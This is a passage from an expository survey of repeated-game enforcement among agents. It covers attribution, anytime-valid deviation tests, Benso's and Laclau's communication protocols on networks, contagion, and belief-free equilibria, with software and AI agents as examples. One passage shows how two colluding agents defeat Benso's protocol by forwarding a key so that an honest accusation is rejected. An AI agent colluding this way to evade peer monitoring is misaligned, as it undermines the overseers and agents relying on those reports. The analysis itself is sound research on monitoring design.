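The payments between agents 1 and 2 relied on evidence about which of them was more likely to be careless, but evidence about who didn't deviate can be enough. Suppose the signal is again "ok" or "fault", and the service records it automatically. Agent 3 uses the service but can't affect whether it fails. After a fault, agents 1 and 2 each pay agent 3 the 1.67 needed to deter carelessness. In return, agent 3 pays each of them a fixed 0.167 per round. On average the payments cancel, so agents 1 and 2 both get 1, and nobody learns which of them caused a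 fault.

Rahman and Obara (2010) generalize this idea in *Mediated Partnerships*. They call a deviation *attributable* if, under some behaviour by the group, the evidence can identify some individual as innocent. An earlier version, *Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships* (2008), separates attribution from detection. A group must be able to detect disobedience to enforce an outcome at all. It must also be able to attribute disobedience when its payments have to balance, so that every penalty one member pays goes to another member.

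Agent 3 now profits from faults, so the arrangement fails if it can cause them or if the others depend on its reports. The agent that collects the penalties must be one whose own deviations wouldn't produce the same evidence.

The group can sometimes create an innocent party where none exists. Suppose again that agents 1 and 2 are the only agents and that the only signals are "ok" and "fault", with "ok" having probability 0.3 if both are careless. In each round, with probability 90%, a mediator tells both agents to be careful. Otherwise it picks one of them at random and secretly tells only that agent to be careless. Rahman and Obara call this agent a *secret principal*.

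After the round, the mediator reveals its instructions. If agent 2 was the secret principal and a fault occurred, agent 1 pays agent 2. Agent 2 can't be to blame for the extra faults, because it could only have disobeyed by being careful, which would have made a fault less likely. When agent 1 is told to be careful, it assigns a 5.3% probability to agent 2 being the secret principal. In that case, carelessness raises the chance of a fault from 0.4 to 0.7. A payment of 32 is enough to deter agent 1, because being careless raises the amount it expects to pay by 0.053 × 0.3 × 32, or about 0.5.

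The secret principal's carelessness wastes some effort, so each agent averages 0.95 instead of 1. That is still better than the 0.833 they could get from punishing both after a fault. With a secret principal in only 2% of rounds, they would average 0.99, but the payment would have to be about 165.

A public signal that by itself identifies the deviator is therefore sufficient for efficient cooperation, but not necessary. Sugaya (2012) attributes the efficiency loss in Radner, Myerson and Maskin's example to a focus on strategies that depend only on the public record. His folk theorem covers payoffs above a stage-game Nash equilibrium. If players can send public messages and use private information, it requires only that, for each player, some other player has signals that distinguish all of that player's actions.

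### Tests that can run forever

The constructions so far fix penalties for each signal. Capitaine and colleagues instead propose statistical tests, where a group collects evidence and punishes once that evidence is strong enough.

Under the earlier agreement, each agent checks a random tenth of its jobs for errors, with one job per round. An agent's score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.95/0.90 after each round without a check and by 0.05/0.10 after each round with one. Each factor measures how strongly that round's evidence favours a checking rate of 5% over the agreed 10%. If the agent complies, the expected factor is exactly 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. *Ville's inequality* then guarantees that the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if the game never ends. An agent that never checks reaches 20 after 56 rounds.

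Capitaine and colleagues call a test of this kind *anytime-valid*, because the limit on false alarms holds no matter when the group checks the score. They also bound the expected time until a deviation triggers punishment. But this method covers only deviations that stay the same over time, and its strategies form a Nash equilibrium that need not be subgame perfect.

The example suggests why changing behaviour is a problem. The score tends to fall while an agent complies, so the agent can later deviate for longer before the score reaches a given level. After 100 typical compliant rounds, it could stop checking for 94 rounds instead of 56 before the score reached 20.

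Their other method, which covers any deviation, divides the game into batches of fixed length and tests each one separately, so good behaviour in one batch can't offset a deviation in the next. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, in a relaxed sense that lets players disregard very unlikely histories, but false alarms accumulate. If each batch had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, compliant agents would have a 63% chance of triggering permanent punishment within a thousand batches.

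*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) uses similar scores to test whether agents are playing an equilibrium of the stage game. For each agent and each alternative action, the score grows when the alternative would have given the agent a higher payoff. With four agents, two actions each and a 5% limit on false alarms, the test reports a deviation when any score reaches 8/0.05 = 160. The expected detection time is at most proportional to 1/η², apart from a logarithmic term, where η is the agent's average missed gain as a fraction of the range of payoffs.

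A test that compares behaviour with the stage-game equilibrium can't be used directly to enforce cooperation. In the computing pool, an agent that keeps to its quota gives up 0.5 in every round, so the test would report all four compliant agents after 32 rounds. Gauthier and colleagues also describe a version that compares behaviour with a specified policy, which is closer to what an agreement requires. Their main test assumes that the agents' joint behaviour has the same probabilities in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

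Both papers assume that the tester sees every action and knows which agent took it. The tester only has to decide whether the record departs from the agreed behaviour, not who was responsible. The two code reviewers could not use these tests as they stand, because neither sees whether the other was careful.

They could build a test from the fault signals instead, but it would need to protect innocent agents from being blamed for the other agent's carelessness as well as for bad luck. Suppose a score for agent 1 measures how much better its carelessness explains the faults than careful work by both agents does. If agent 1 is careless, the score reaches 20 after about 8 rounds on average. If agent 2 is careless instead, agent 1's score still reaches 20, after about 21 rounds, because faults in both modules become more common. Limiting false alarms when everyone complies doesn't prevent the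 test from wrongly blaming agent 1 in this case.

The remedy is to compare the two suspects directly. A fault in module 1 is three times as likely if agent 1 is the careless one than if agent 2 is, and the reverse holds for module 2. An "ok" signal is equally likely in both cases. If one of them is careless in every round, the odds that it is that agent rather than the other reach 20 to 1 after about 14 rounds. Without separate fault signals, the odds would stay at 1 to 1.

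### When evidence only shifts suspicion

In the repeated-game constructions, agents carry out penalties even though they know the fault was an accident. Real punishers may be unwilling to do that. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study a defender, such as a state facing cyberattacks, that gains by retaliating against the right attacker and loses by retaliating against the wrong one. Because the potential attackers' benefits from attacking vary, some attacks happen in equilibrium, and the defender has to work out who was responsible.

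The defender's conclusion about who attacked depends on the evidence and on how aggressive it expects each attacker to be. Suppose two attackers are equally likely to strike, and their attacks look the same. After an attack, the defender suspects each with probability 50%. If attacker 1 becomes three times as likely to strike, the probabilities become 75% for attacker 1 and 25% for attacker 2. Attacker 2 now has less to fear from retaliation, so it becomes more aggressive too. Baliga and colleagues find that one attacker's aggression makes every other attacker more aggressive in this way. A policy of deterring each adversary separately does not account for this effect.

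Attackers can also exploit uncertainty about who is responsible. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses in its attack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a plausible suspect because of earlier attacks. In the model, attackers are more likely to imitate those that are already aggressive and those whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute.

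Better evidence doesn't always improve deterrence. The paper distinguishes false alarms, undetected attacks and attacks that the defender blames on the wrong party. Reducing false alarms helps, and so does detecting more attacks if this doesn't affect how well the defender can identify the attacker. Deterrence also improves if the defender fails to detect attacks it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party. But detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can weaken deterrence, and so can demanding too much certainty.

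For instance, suppose a defender retaliates when it is at least 60% sure who attacked. Of every 100 alarms pointing to a particular attacker, 70 are correct, so the defender retaliates after all of them. A new forensic test then confirms half of the correct alarms and none of the wrong ones. Only 35 of the remaining 65 alarms (54%) are correct, so the defender no longer retaliates after those. The test therefore halves the chance that a guilty attacker suffers retaliation.

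The defender could avoid this by committing in advance to a response for each kind of evidence. In the example, it would promise to retaliate after all 100 alarms, whether or not the test confirmed them. Baliga and colleagues find that such commitments improve deterrence, and that the best one may reduce retaliation when the evidence is especially ambiguous and increase it against attackers that are easy to deter. Attackers can be easy to deter because their attacks are easy to attribute or because they respond strongly to a small increase in retaliation.

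## Which observation networks let the group name the deviator

Even exact evidence can leave a group with two suspects. In the computing pool with four partial logs, every entry is accurate, but only agent 2's log covers agent 3. Suppose agent 2 reports that agent 3 exceeded its quota. Agents 1 and 4 can't check this, so they can't tell whether agent 3 broke the agreement or agent 2 did by making a false report.

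More logs would help, but how many the group needs, and where, depends on who can talk to whom. Theorists study this with networks in which each agent is a node and a link usually joins two agents that see each other's actions. Linked agents are called *neighbours*.

### A single witness

Renault and Tomala's survey includes a case close to the four logs, in which three players in a circle each watch one other player. With the payoffs from the survey's example of two agents that see only each other, the agreed payoffs of players 1 and 2 must again add up to at least 2.

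Renault and Tomala also place players in separate rooms, where each player sees everyone in its room and nobody outside it. Two players in a room can both remain under suspicion, but if there are three, the third player's report shows which of the other two is telling the truth.

When one agent accuses another and nobody else saw what happened, the group could punish both. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2002), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, use this threat in games where watching another agent lowers the watcher's payoff. In outline, they divide time into segments of K rounds and give each agent a monitor. In each segment, the monitor secretly picks one round to watch, and the agent it monitors secretly picks one round to depart from its usual action. At the end of the segment, both simultaneously announce which round they picked and what they did or saw. If the announcements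 conflict, the group punishes both.

A monitor that guessed instead of looking would run at least a 1/K risk of a conflict in each segment, and so would an agent that broke the agreement. With K = 20, that minimum is only 5%, but a severe enough punishment can still deter patient players.

But the group can't keep punishing the same two agents. The play that minmaxes the monitor usually differs from the play that minmaxes the agent it watches, so at some point the group can't push both payoffs any lower. Ben-Porath and Kahneman therefore change the monitors after each conflict, so that the next conflict involves a different pair. With three or more players, each agent then needs at least two others able to watch it, although only one watches at a time.

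### Two witnesses who can speak to everyone

Suppose now that the pool's logs work in both directions. The four agents form a ring, in which agents 1 and 3 are each next to agents 2 and 4. If agent 2 falsely accuses agent 3, agent 4, which also observes agent 3, can contradict agent 2.

In *Communication in repeated games with private monitoring* (1996), Ben-Porath and Kahneman proved a folk theorem for groups in which at least two other players observe each player and everyone can make public announcements. If they are patient enough, players in such a group can sustain any feasible payoffs above their minmax levels. Nava explains in *Repeated Games and Networks* (2015) that the group needs the second observer to sustain arbitrary payoffs because it must be able to penalise inconsistent announcements. One observer is enough for a player whom alternating punishments can deter.

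The announcements can also be private. In *Repeated games with local monitoring and private communication*, Laclau lets each player send different messages to different players and finds that the folk theorem holds if and only if each player has two neighbours. Laclau still assumes that every player can contact every other player directly.

### When messages pass through other agents

In a network of five agents arranged in two triangles, agents 1, 2 and 3 all see one another, as do agents 3, 4 and 5. Every agent has at least two witnesses, so direct communication would be enough to identify a deviator.

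If messages can travel only between neighbours, all messages from agents 1 and 2 reach agents 4 and 5 through agent 3. Agent 3 could blame agent 2 when agent 1 deviates, or report a deviation when there was none. Agents 1 and 2 would know that agent 3 was lying, but they could tell agents 4 and 5 only through agent 3.

A network is *2-connected* if it stays connected when any one agent is removed. The two triangles are not 2-connected, because removing agent 3 disconnects them from each other. Adding a link between agents 2 and 4 would make the network 2-connected.

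Renault and Tomala (1998), in *Repeated proximity games*, proved that a folk theorem holds for every payoff function if and only if the network is 2-connected. Their model allows one-way observation links, like those in the original four logs. With such links, the condition requires two separate directed routes from any player to any other, which a one-way ring doesn't provide. Renault and Tomala interpret the result to mean that a single player is unable to distort the information others pass on exactly when no player is essential for communication.

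The phrase "for every payoff function" means that a network that isn't 2-connected makes some agreements unenforceable in some games, but the agents in a particular game may still be able to enforce theirs. The computing pool, for instance, has a collective punishment that works no matter who deviated.

Players in the 1998 model can't send separate messages, so they have to communicate through their actions, much as agent 2 could report agent 3 by switching between complying with its quota and exceeding it in a prearranged pattern. This doesn't reduce their overall payoffs, because they don't discount future ones. The result also concerns Nash equilibrium, which allows empty threats.

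#### What authentication keys add

*Fault Reporting in Partially Known Networks and Folk Theorems* (Tomala, 2011) studies players who know their own neighbours but not the rest of the network. When a player chooses a faulty action, a communication protocol starts, and it must end by publicly revealing that player's identity. Tomala proves that such a protocol exists if and only if the network is 2-connected.

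The requirement is weaker if players can share authentication keys, secrets that let the receiver of a message check who wrote it. A suitable distribution of keys and a protocol then exist if and only if the network is *2-edge-connected*, meaning it stays connected when any one link is removed. The two triangles meet this condition because cutting one side of a triangle leaves a route along the other two.

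Suppose agents 1 and 2 each use keys to authenticate a report to agents 4 and 5 in every round, and agent 3 delivers the reports. Agent 3 can't alter or invent a report. It can withhold them, but if both are missing and at most one agent is at fault, agents 4 and 5 know it is agent 3. If agent 3 withholds only agent 1's report, agent 2 can confirm in its own report that agent 1 wrote one.

This reasoning fails if a single link connects two halves of a network. Suppose agents A and B are at the two ends of the link, and A tells the others in its half that nothing has arrived from B. They can't tell whether B has stopped sending messages or A is hiding them. Keys don't help, because there is no message to check.

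Computer scientists make a related distinction between authenticating links and authenticating the processes that write messages. Chotkan, Cox and colleagues (2024) describe classical protocols based on each in *Reliable Communication in Hybrid Authentication and Trust Models*. An authenticated link lets agent 4 verify that a message came from agent 3, but agent 4 needs the author to be authenticated to verify that agent 2 wrote the text. Even then, agent 2 might be lying about what it saw. Ruling that out would take something like a signed log of the action itself.

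### Benso's protocol for a ring

Benso extends the 2-connectedness result to players who discount future payoffs and must be willing to carry out their threats. Players see their neighbours' actions and can send messages only to them. A player can choose which neighbours to address, but each of them sees the same text.

Suppose agent 3 in the ring of four exceeds its quota in round 10. Agents 2 and 4 see this, and agent 1 doesn't. Agent 1 needs to learn that agent 3 deviated without having to trust either of its neighbours. The number n′ is the length of the longest cycle in the network, where a cycle is a closed route that visits no agent twice. In this ring, n′ = 4. The protocol works as follows:

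1. **Random keys.** In every round, each agent sends its neighbours a new random number between 0 and 1. This is its key for that round, and nobody except its neighbours sees it.
2. **Accusations.** From round 11, agents 2 and 4 include in every message that agent 3 deviated in round 10.
3. **Exposing a lie.** An agent that catches a neighbour lying passes on the neighbour's key from the round of the lie. An agent that hasn't caught a lie passes on a random number instead.
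4. **Cross-checking.** Other agents forward these numbers around the ring. Agent 1 compares any number it receives for agent 2 with the key that agent 2 sent it directly. A match means that someone next to agent 2 has called it a liar.
5. **Decoding.** Agents that don't yet know who deviated wait until the end of a block of 2n′ − 3 rounds, here five. They accept an accusation if the same neighbour made it at least n′ − 1 times, here three, and the key from the first of those rounds hasn't arrived from another neighbour by the last.
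6. **Passing it on.** An agent that has accepted the accusation repeats it to its neighbours in the next block. There are n′ − 3 blocks, so the ring of four needs only one.

The protocol relies on news that can travel in two directions. In a 2-connected network with at least three agents, any two agents lie on a common cycle, so if a false accusation reaches agent 1 from one side, evidence against it can arrive from the other.

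#### False accusations

Agents may want to accuse an innocent neighbour, because those who carry out a punishment receive a bonus afterwards. Suppose agent 2 falsely accuses agent 3. Agent 3 knows that it complied, so it sends agent 2's key to agent 4, which forwards it to agent 1. Agent 1 sees that the key matches and rejects the accusation. Agent 4 isn't next to agent 2, so it would have had to guess the key to produce a match alone.

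The group doesn't punish agent 2 for this lie. The lie has changed nothing, so agent 2 gained nothing from it.

#### Guilty agents that fight back

A guilty agent 3 could use the same method to discredit an honest accuser. Benso addresses this by counting lies. To stop an accusation from getting through on one side, agents there must lie in at least n′ − 1 rounds, either by withholding the accusation or by exposing the key of an agent that told the truth. In the ring of four, stopping it on both sides would take 3 + 3 = 6 lies. The block has only five rounds and at most one agent lies in each, so the accusation should get through on at least one side.

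This count has a gap in the first block because it assumes that no agent lies on both sides, but the deviator is next to both accusers. Agent 3 can expose the keys of agents 2 and 4 in a single message, so three well-timed messages are enough to block both sides.

In the ring of four, one extra rule fixes the gap in Benso's proof. If agents 2 and 4 both accuse agent 3 in the same round, agent 1 can accept the accusation whatever keys it has received, because it hears from both directly and at most one of them can be lying. In a longer ring, no agent other than the deviator is next to both accusers, so the proof would need a different repair. Laclau's *Local Communication in Repeated Games with Local Monitoring* (2012) treats the four-player case with a five-round protocol and has separate rules for keys that a witness receives from the deviator.

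#### Punishment and reward

Once the communication phase is over, punishment and reward follow as in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof.

If the punishers have to randomise, their rewards again depend on the actions they took, but each agent has seen only what its neighbours did during the punishment. The agents therefore use the protocol a second time, at the start of the reward phase, to share the full list of actions.

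### What the delay does to deterrence

According to Benso, everyone knows who deviated after at most

L = 1 + (n′ − 3)(2n′ − 3)

rounds. For the ring of four, L = 1 + 1 × 5 = 6. If agent 3 deviates in round 10, its punishment begins in round 17.

Suppose the punishment then lasts forever and gives agent 3 a payoff of 0. Until it starts, the other three agents keep to their quotas. Agent 3 has no reason to do the same, because it will be punished whatever it does. It therefore exceeds its quota in all seven rounds from 10 to 16 and gets 1.5 in each, which gives it an average discounted payoff of 1.5(1 − δ⁷). Complying would give it 1. The threat deters agent 3 only if

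δ⁷ ≥ 1/3, that is, if δ ≥ 0.855.

If everyone saw the deviation at once, δ ≥ 1/3 would be enough to deter it. At δ = 0.8, grim trigger with a complete log works easily, but an agent in the ring can get 1.19 by cheating until the punishment arrives.

Most of the delay comes from guarding against lies. If agents could trust every message, agent 1 would learn of the deviation in round 11 and all three could start punishing in round 12. The condition would then be δ² ≥ 1/3, or δ ≥ 0.577.

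The delay grows roughly with the square of the length of the longest cycle. The table shows the results of Benso's formula for larger rings, with the payoffs kept at 1 for complying, 1.5 for cheating and 0 for being punished.

| Agents in the ring | Rounds until everyone knows (L) | Lowest δ that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.855 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.934 |
| 6 | 28 | 0.963 |
| 10 | 120 | 0.991 |
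| 20 | 630 | 0.998 |

Extra links don't necessarily shorten the delay the formula gives. Four agents that all see one another also have a longest cycle of 4, so L = 6, even though they would know at once who had deviated.

The delay may be less of a problem for software agents than the table suggests. Benso's model allows one exchange of messages per round of play. If the agents set their quotas once an hour but could exchange messages every second, they could finish the protocol before the next round, and the threshold for the ring of four would go back to 1/3.

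### Agents that see only their own payoffs

In Laclau's model, an agent's payoff depends on its own action and those of its neighbours. The agent sees this payoff but not the other agents' actions. If a single neighbour changes its action, the payoff always changes too, so the agent can detect that a neighbour has deviated but may not know which one.

Communication is much easier than in Benso's model because every agent can write to every other agent, either privately or in a group message that shows all recipients who else received it. The folk theorem then holds for all payoff functions of this kind if and only if no two agents have the same neighbours, not counting each other.

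The ring of four fails this condition. Agents 1 and 3 both have agents 2 and 4 as neighbours, so a deviation by either one changes the payoffs of the same two agents. Agents 2 and 4 can't tell whether agent 1 or agent 3 deviated, even if they combine their reports.

In a ring of five agents, agent 1 is next to agents 2 and 5, and agent 3 is next to agents 2 and 4. If agent 2's payoff changes, agent 2 suspects agents 1 and 3. Agent 5 will also have noticed a change if agent 1 deviated, and agent 4 will have noticed one if agent 3 did.

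#### Confession and a count of votes

After every round, each agent publicly announces which agents it considers innocent. An agent that noticed nothing names itself and its neighbours. If its payoff changed unexpectedly, it names everyone except its neighbours. An agent that deviated must confess by naming everyone except itself. If agent 1 deviates in the ring of five, the announcements are as follows:

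| Agent | What it knows | Agents it calls innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It deviated | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | Its payoff changed | 2, 4, 5 |
| 3 | Nothing unusual | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | Nothing unusual | 3, 4, 5 |
| 5 | Its payoff changed | 2, 3, 5 |

The group clears any agent that at least two agents vote innocent. Agents 2 to 5 each have four innocent votes and agent 1 has none, so agent 1 is the only suspect.

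The confession matters when another agent covers for the deviator. Suppose agent 5 pretends that it noticed nothing and calls agent 1 innocent. If agent 1 also denied the deviation, it would have two votes for its innocence instead of one, and the group would clear it. But Laclau assumes that only one agent departs from the strategy at a time. Agent 5 is deviating now, so agent 1, which deviated in the previous round, follows the strategy by confessing and stays under suspicion.

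The basic construction relies on the cheater, agent 1, to confess. Agent 1 is indifferent between confessing and lying, because it can't escape punishment by lying alone. Laclau shows how to make it prefer confessing, by giving it half the usual bonus in the reward phase if it does. If it got the full bonus, an agent that would be worse off punishing someone else could refuse, confess and still get the full bonus.

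#### Punishing an agent and its only monitor

Laclau's condition allows some agents to have only one neighbour. In a line of four agents, 1–2–3–4, only agent 2's payoff depends on what agent 1 does. If agent 2 reports a deviation and agent 1 denies it, the others again have one agent's word against another's.

This time the group can punish both suspects. Only agent 2 can affect agent 1's payoff, and no agent is a neighbour of both, so agents 1 and 2 minmax each other and agent 3 helps to minmax agent 2. Neither suspect receives the full bonus afterwards. In the server reserve example, by contrast, agent 3 could withhold an hour from one suspect only by giving it to the other.

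The group punishes both agents even when everyone knows from the evidence that only agent 2 deviated. Otherwise, agent 2 could choose its deviation so that it was punished either alone or together with agent 1, whichever it preferred.

#### Why shared neighbours cause trouble

To show that the condition is necessary, Laclau constructs a game for any network in which two agents have the same neighbours. Agents 1 and 3 are such a pair in the ring of four. Apart from some small terms, agent 2 gets 1 if agents 1 and 3 choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If either of them tosses a coin to choose its action, agent 2 gets 1 half the time, whichever one it is.

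Agent 2 has one action that holds agent 1 to 0 and another that holds agent 3 to 0. Whenever agent 2 punishes one of them, the other can average 4 by tossing coins. The amounts agents 1 and 3 can secure therefore add up to about 4, while the agreement gives them 1 each. This violates joint rationality, so at least one of them gains by deviating.

The network matters less if payoffs reveal who deviated. If agent 2 lost 0.5 when agent 1 deviated and 0.3 when agent 3 did, it could tell which of them had deviated even in a ring of four. The published version of Laclau's paper proves that the folk theorem holds on any network when payoffs satisfy an identifiability condition of this type. The network condition also depends on agents being able to write to everyone. *A folk theorem for repeated games played on a network* (Laclau 2012) gives a different condition for agents that see only their payoffs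 and can write only to their neighbours.

#### More links can make things worse

Adding a link never breaks 2-connectedness, the condition that matters when agents see actions, but it can give two agents the same neighbours, which is a problem when agents see only payoffs. If everyone is linked to everyone else, any deviation changes all the payoffs, so each agent suspects all the others. The table compares some small networks. Its first three conditions apply when agents see their neighbours' actions, and the last applies when they see only their own payoffs.

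| Network | Two neighbours each (messages to anyone) | 2-connected (messages to neighbours) | 2-edge-connected (with keys) | No two agents with the same neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of four | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ring of five | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two triangles sharing an agent | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Line of four | No | No | No | Yes |
| Four agents, all linked | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
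| One hub linked to three others | No | No | No | No |

The hub in the last row could be an orchestrating AI agent that gives work to three others, which have no contact with one another. This network fails all four conditions. Only the hub can report on the other agents' work, and if it sees only the combined result, it can't tell which of them deviated.

### How far the assumptions can stretch

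Benso and Laclau both allow a different agent to deviate in each round, but not two in the same round. In the ring of four, two colluding agents can defeat Benso's protocol. Suppose agent 3 exceeds its quota and agent 2 agrees not to report it. Agent 4 truthfully accuses agent 3. Agent 3 then passes agent 4's key to agent 2, which forwards it to agent 1. Agent 1 finds a match and rejects agent 4's accusation, which is the only true report it has received.

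Benso conjectures that the main ideas would extend to k deviators per round if the network were 2k-connected, with k disjoint cycles through every pair of agents. For k = 2, each agent would need at least four neighbours, and the smallest network that qualifies has five agents that all see one another. Benso asks whether a more efficient protocol would need fewer links. Another open question is which kind of equilibrium to use when deviators form a coalition and may share what they know.

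Cryptographers have studied networks with several dishonest members. *Probabilistic reliability and privacy of communication using multicast in general neighbor networks* (Renault and Tomala, 2007) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for passing information reliably and secretly when an adversary controls some of the nodes. Laclau points out that these techniques don't carry over directly to repeated games, because they assume that the same players are dishonest throughout. In a repeated game, an agent that has been honest may later have a reason to lie.

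Sending messages also doesn't lower an agent's payoff in these models. Benso's agents send them in every round, even when nothing has happened, and in a ring of 20 each message can hold more than 10,000 entries. Software could handle this volume, and a random number of ordinary length would serve as a key, since the chance of guessing it is tiny. Incentives are a bigger concern, because one missing report never changes the outcome of Benso's protocol. If sending a message lowered an agent's payoff even slightly, the agent would have a reason to skip it. If all the agents reasoned this way, nobody would report anything.

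Benso and Laclau assume that everyone knows the network. Tomala shows that knowing one's own neighbours can be enough to identify a deviator, at least when the aim is a Nash equilibrium. Benso's agents also need n′ to know how long the blocks last. Finding the longest cycle in a large network is computationally hard, but the agents could use the total number of agents instead and accept a longer delay.

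Someone still has to make sure the network is 2-connected, and a diagram of who watches whom may be misleading. If agents 2 and 4 both send their reports to agent 1 through the same company's server, that server can alter or withhold both, just as agent 3 could in the two triangles.

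## Enforcement that never names a deviator

The ring of four exchanges messages for up to six rounds before it punishes agent 3, mostly to guard against false accusations. The agents can respond much sooner if they send no messages and learn of a violation from the punishment itself. Each agent complies until it sees a neighbour exceed its quota, then exceeds its own from the next round on. Game theorists call this strategy *contagion*. Michihiro Kandori analysed it in 1992 and Glenn Ellison in 1994, both for large populations whose members meet at random without learning one another's identities.

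### How a deviation spreads through the ring

Suppose agent 3 exceeds its quota in round 10. Agents 2 and 4 see this and exceed theirs in round 11. Agent 1 sees them do it and does the same in round 12.

| Round | Agents over quota | Agent 3's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.5 |
| 12 onwards | All four | 0 |

Deviating gives agent 3 an average payoff of (1 − δ)(1.5 + 0.5δ), while complying gives 1, so the threat deters agent 3 when δ ≥ 0.414. The threshold was 1/3 with a log that everyone can read and 0.855 with Benso's protocol.

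Contagion needs no defence against lies, because an agent can raise a false alarm only by exceeding its own quota, which is punished like any other deviation. Agent 1 also doesn't have to identify who deviated first. But even if agent 3 exceeded its quota by accident, all four agents end up with 0 permanently, as they do under Nash reversion.

In this ring, agent 2 can't contain the damage by ignoring the deviation it saw, because agent 4 also saw it and agent 1 will learn of it from agent 4 anyway. Agent 2 therefore exceeds its quota too, since doing so gives it an extra 0.5 in every round.

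The original one-way logs, in which only agent 2 watches agent 3, make containment possible. The news now travels from agent 2 to agent 1 and then to agent 4, so agent 3 gets 1.5, 1 and 0.5 before its payoff falls to 0. That raises the threshold to 0.544. But suppose agent 3 deviates in the very first round, so that agent 2 knows nobody else can have started it. If agent 2 passes the deviation on, it gets 1, then 0.5, then 0 forever. If it keeps complying, agents 1 and 4 never find out, and agent 2 gets 0.5 in every round. It prefers to pass the deviation on only if

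(1 − δ)(1 + 0.5δ) ≥ 0.5, that is, if δ ≤ 0.618.

So a very patient agent would stay quiet, and agent 3 would go unpunished. The agents can avoid this by dividing the rounds among separate games, as the code reviewers did. At δ = 0.9, five separate games give an effective discount factor of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, which lies between the two limits. Later deviations are less of a problem, because agent 2 can't tell whether agent 3 deviated first or was responding to an earlier deviation. If other agents have already stopped complying, agent 2 has little to gain from continuing to comply.

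In Kandori and Ellison's setting, players pair up at random each round to play a *prisoner's dilemma*. As in the code-review example, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so in a population of 1,000 a single defection spreads to almost everyone within about 15 rounds. Contagion therefore supports cooperation as long as (1 − δ) log N is small, where N is the number of players. At δ = 0.99 and N = 1,000, it is only 0.07.

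### One agent that always defects

Under contagion, agents respond to any defection by ceasing to cooperate, so a single agent that always defects is enough to end cooperation. If agent 3 exceeds its quota in every round, compliance in the two-way ring ends by round 3, even though agents 1, 2 and 4 could have kept complying without agent 3, earning 0.5 each. The risk grows with group size. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of being such a defector, the chance that a group contains at least one is 4% for a group of four and 63% for a group of a hundred.

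Ellison recognised this weakness in 1994. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that in large groups it affects much more than contagion. Their theorem applies when each player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action, as in the computing pool.

Suppose 10,000 agents share a large pool, with payoffs scaled so that each complying agent adds 2/N to everyone's payoff and gives up 1. Each has a 1% chance of being a persistent violator. There will be about 100 of them, but nobody knows the exact number. An ordinary agent that copies their behaviour makes the group look as if it had, say, 101 persistent violators instead of 100, and those two numbers are almost equally likely to begin with. The group can't respond harshly to one and mildly to the other at every possible number, so the ordinary agent has little to fear. In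 equilibrium the average share of rounds in which ordinary agents comply is at most

((1 + c)/c) × Δ.

With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, c is the smallest amount by which a violator out-earns a complying agent in the same round, which is 1/3 here. Δ measures how much one extra violator shifts the probabilities of the different totals, and is about 0.04 here. Ordinary agents therefore comply in at most 16% of rounds, however patient they are.

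The bound holds even if a log shows everyone's actions, because knowing which agent exceeded its quota doesn't help when the only punishment, exceeding one's own quota, hurts everybody equally. The bound no longer applies if the group can exclude violators, because an agent's payoff then depends on what the others think of that agent in particular.

In a companion paper, *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky let randomly matched players recognise their partners. Each pair could then run its own grim trigger, unaffected by defectors elsewhere, but in a large group this is too weak to deter defection. In a group of 1,000, two particular agents meet about once in 1,000 rounds, and at δ = 0.99 a payoff that far away is worth almost nothing today. Third parties must therefore punish defection too, which requires them to learn who defected. If players can communicate only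 through their actions, each meeting conveys one bit, and the group needs a number of rounds proportional to N to keep track of N players. Cooperation therefore disappears as (1 − δ)N grows large.

Players can restore cooperation by talking to each other. When two players meet, they exchange blacklists of those who have defected against an ordinary player, and each defects against anyone on its list. News then reaches the whole population in a number of rounds proportional to log N, as it does under contagion, but only the listed players are punished. These simple blacklists are only approximately an equilibrium, because they break down in the unlikely event that a large part of the population always defects. A more complicated version, in which players cooperate only after learning that enough of the others are not persistent defectors, is an exact equilibrium. In large groups that probably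 contain persistent defectors, any cooperative equilibrium requires messages long enough to describe the individual reputations of a substantial share of the population, so enforcement in these groups has to name deviators.

### Making the other agent indifferent

Contagion works only if an agent that sees its neighbour over quota can be sure the observation is correct. With noisy private signals, simple trigger strategies break down. *Belief-free equilibria* avoid the problem by making each player's strategy optimal whatever the other has seen, so neither player needs to estimate what the other believes.

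The two code reviewers can do this. Their payoffs are as before, with 1 each if both are careful and 1.5 for an agent that is careless alone, and each private signal is again wrong 1% of the time. Each agent now follows a simple machine with two states:

- In the *careful* state it reviews carefully. After a bad signal it switches to the careless state with probability β.
- In the *careless* state it reviews carelessly. After a good signal it switches back with probability β.

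Let V be agent 1's average payoff from now on if agent 2 is in the careful state, and W its payoff if agent 2 is in the careless state. With agent 2 in the careful state, agent 1 gets

- (1 − δ) × 1 + δ(V − 0.01β(V − W)) if it is careful
- (1 − δ) × 1.5 + δ(V − 0.99β(V − W)) if it is careless.

These are equal when 0.5(1 − δ) = 0.98δβ(V − W). The left side is what agent 1 saves by being careless, and the right side is what it expects to lose from the higher chance of a punishment. When agent 2 is in the careless state, the same equation makes agent 1 indifferent, because carelessness again saves 0.5 and makes agent 2 less likely to switch back. The solution is

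V = 0.995, W = 0.005 and β = 0.515(1 − δ)/δ.

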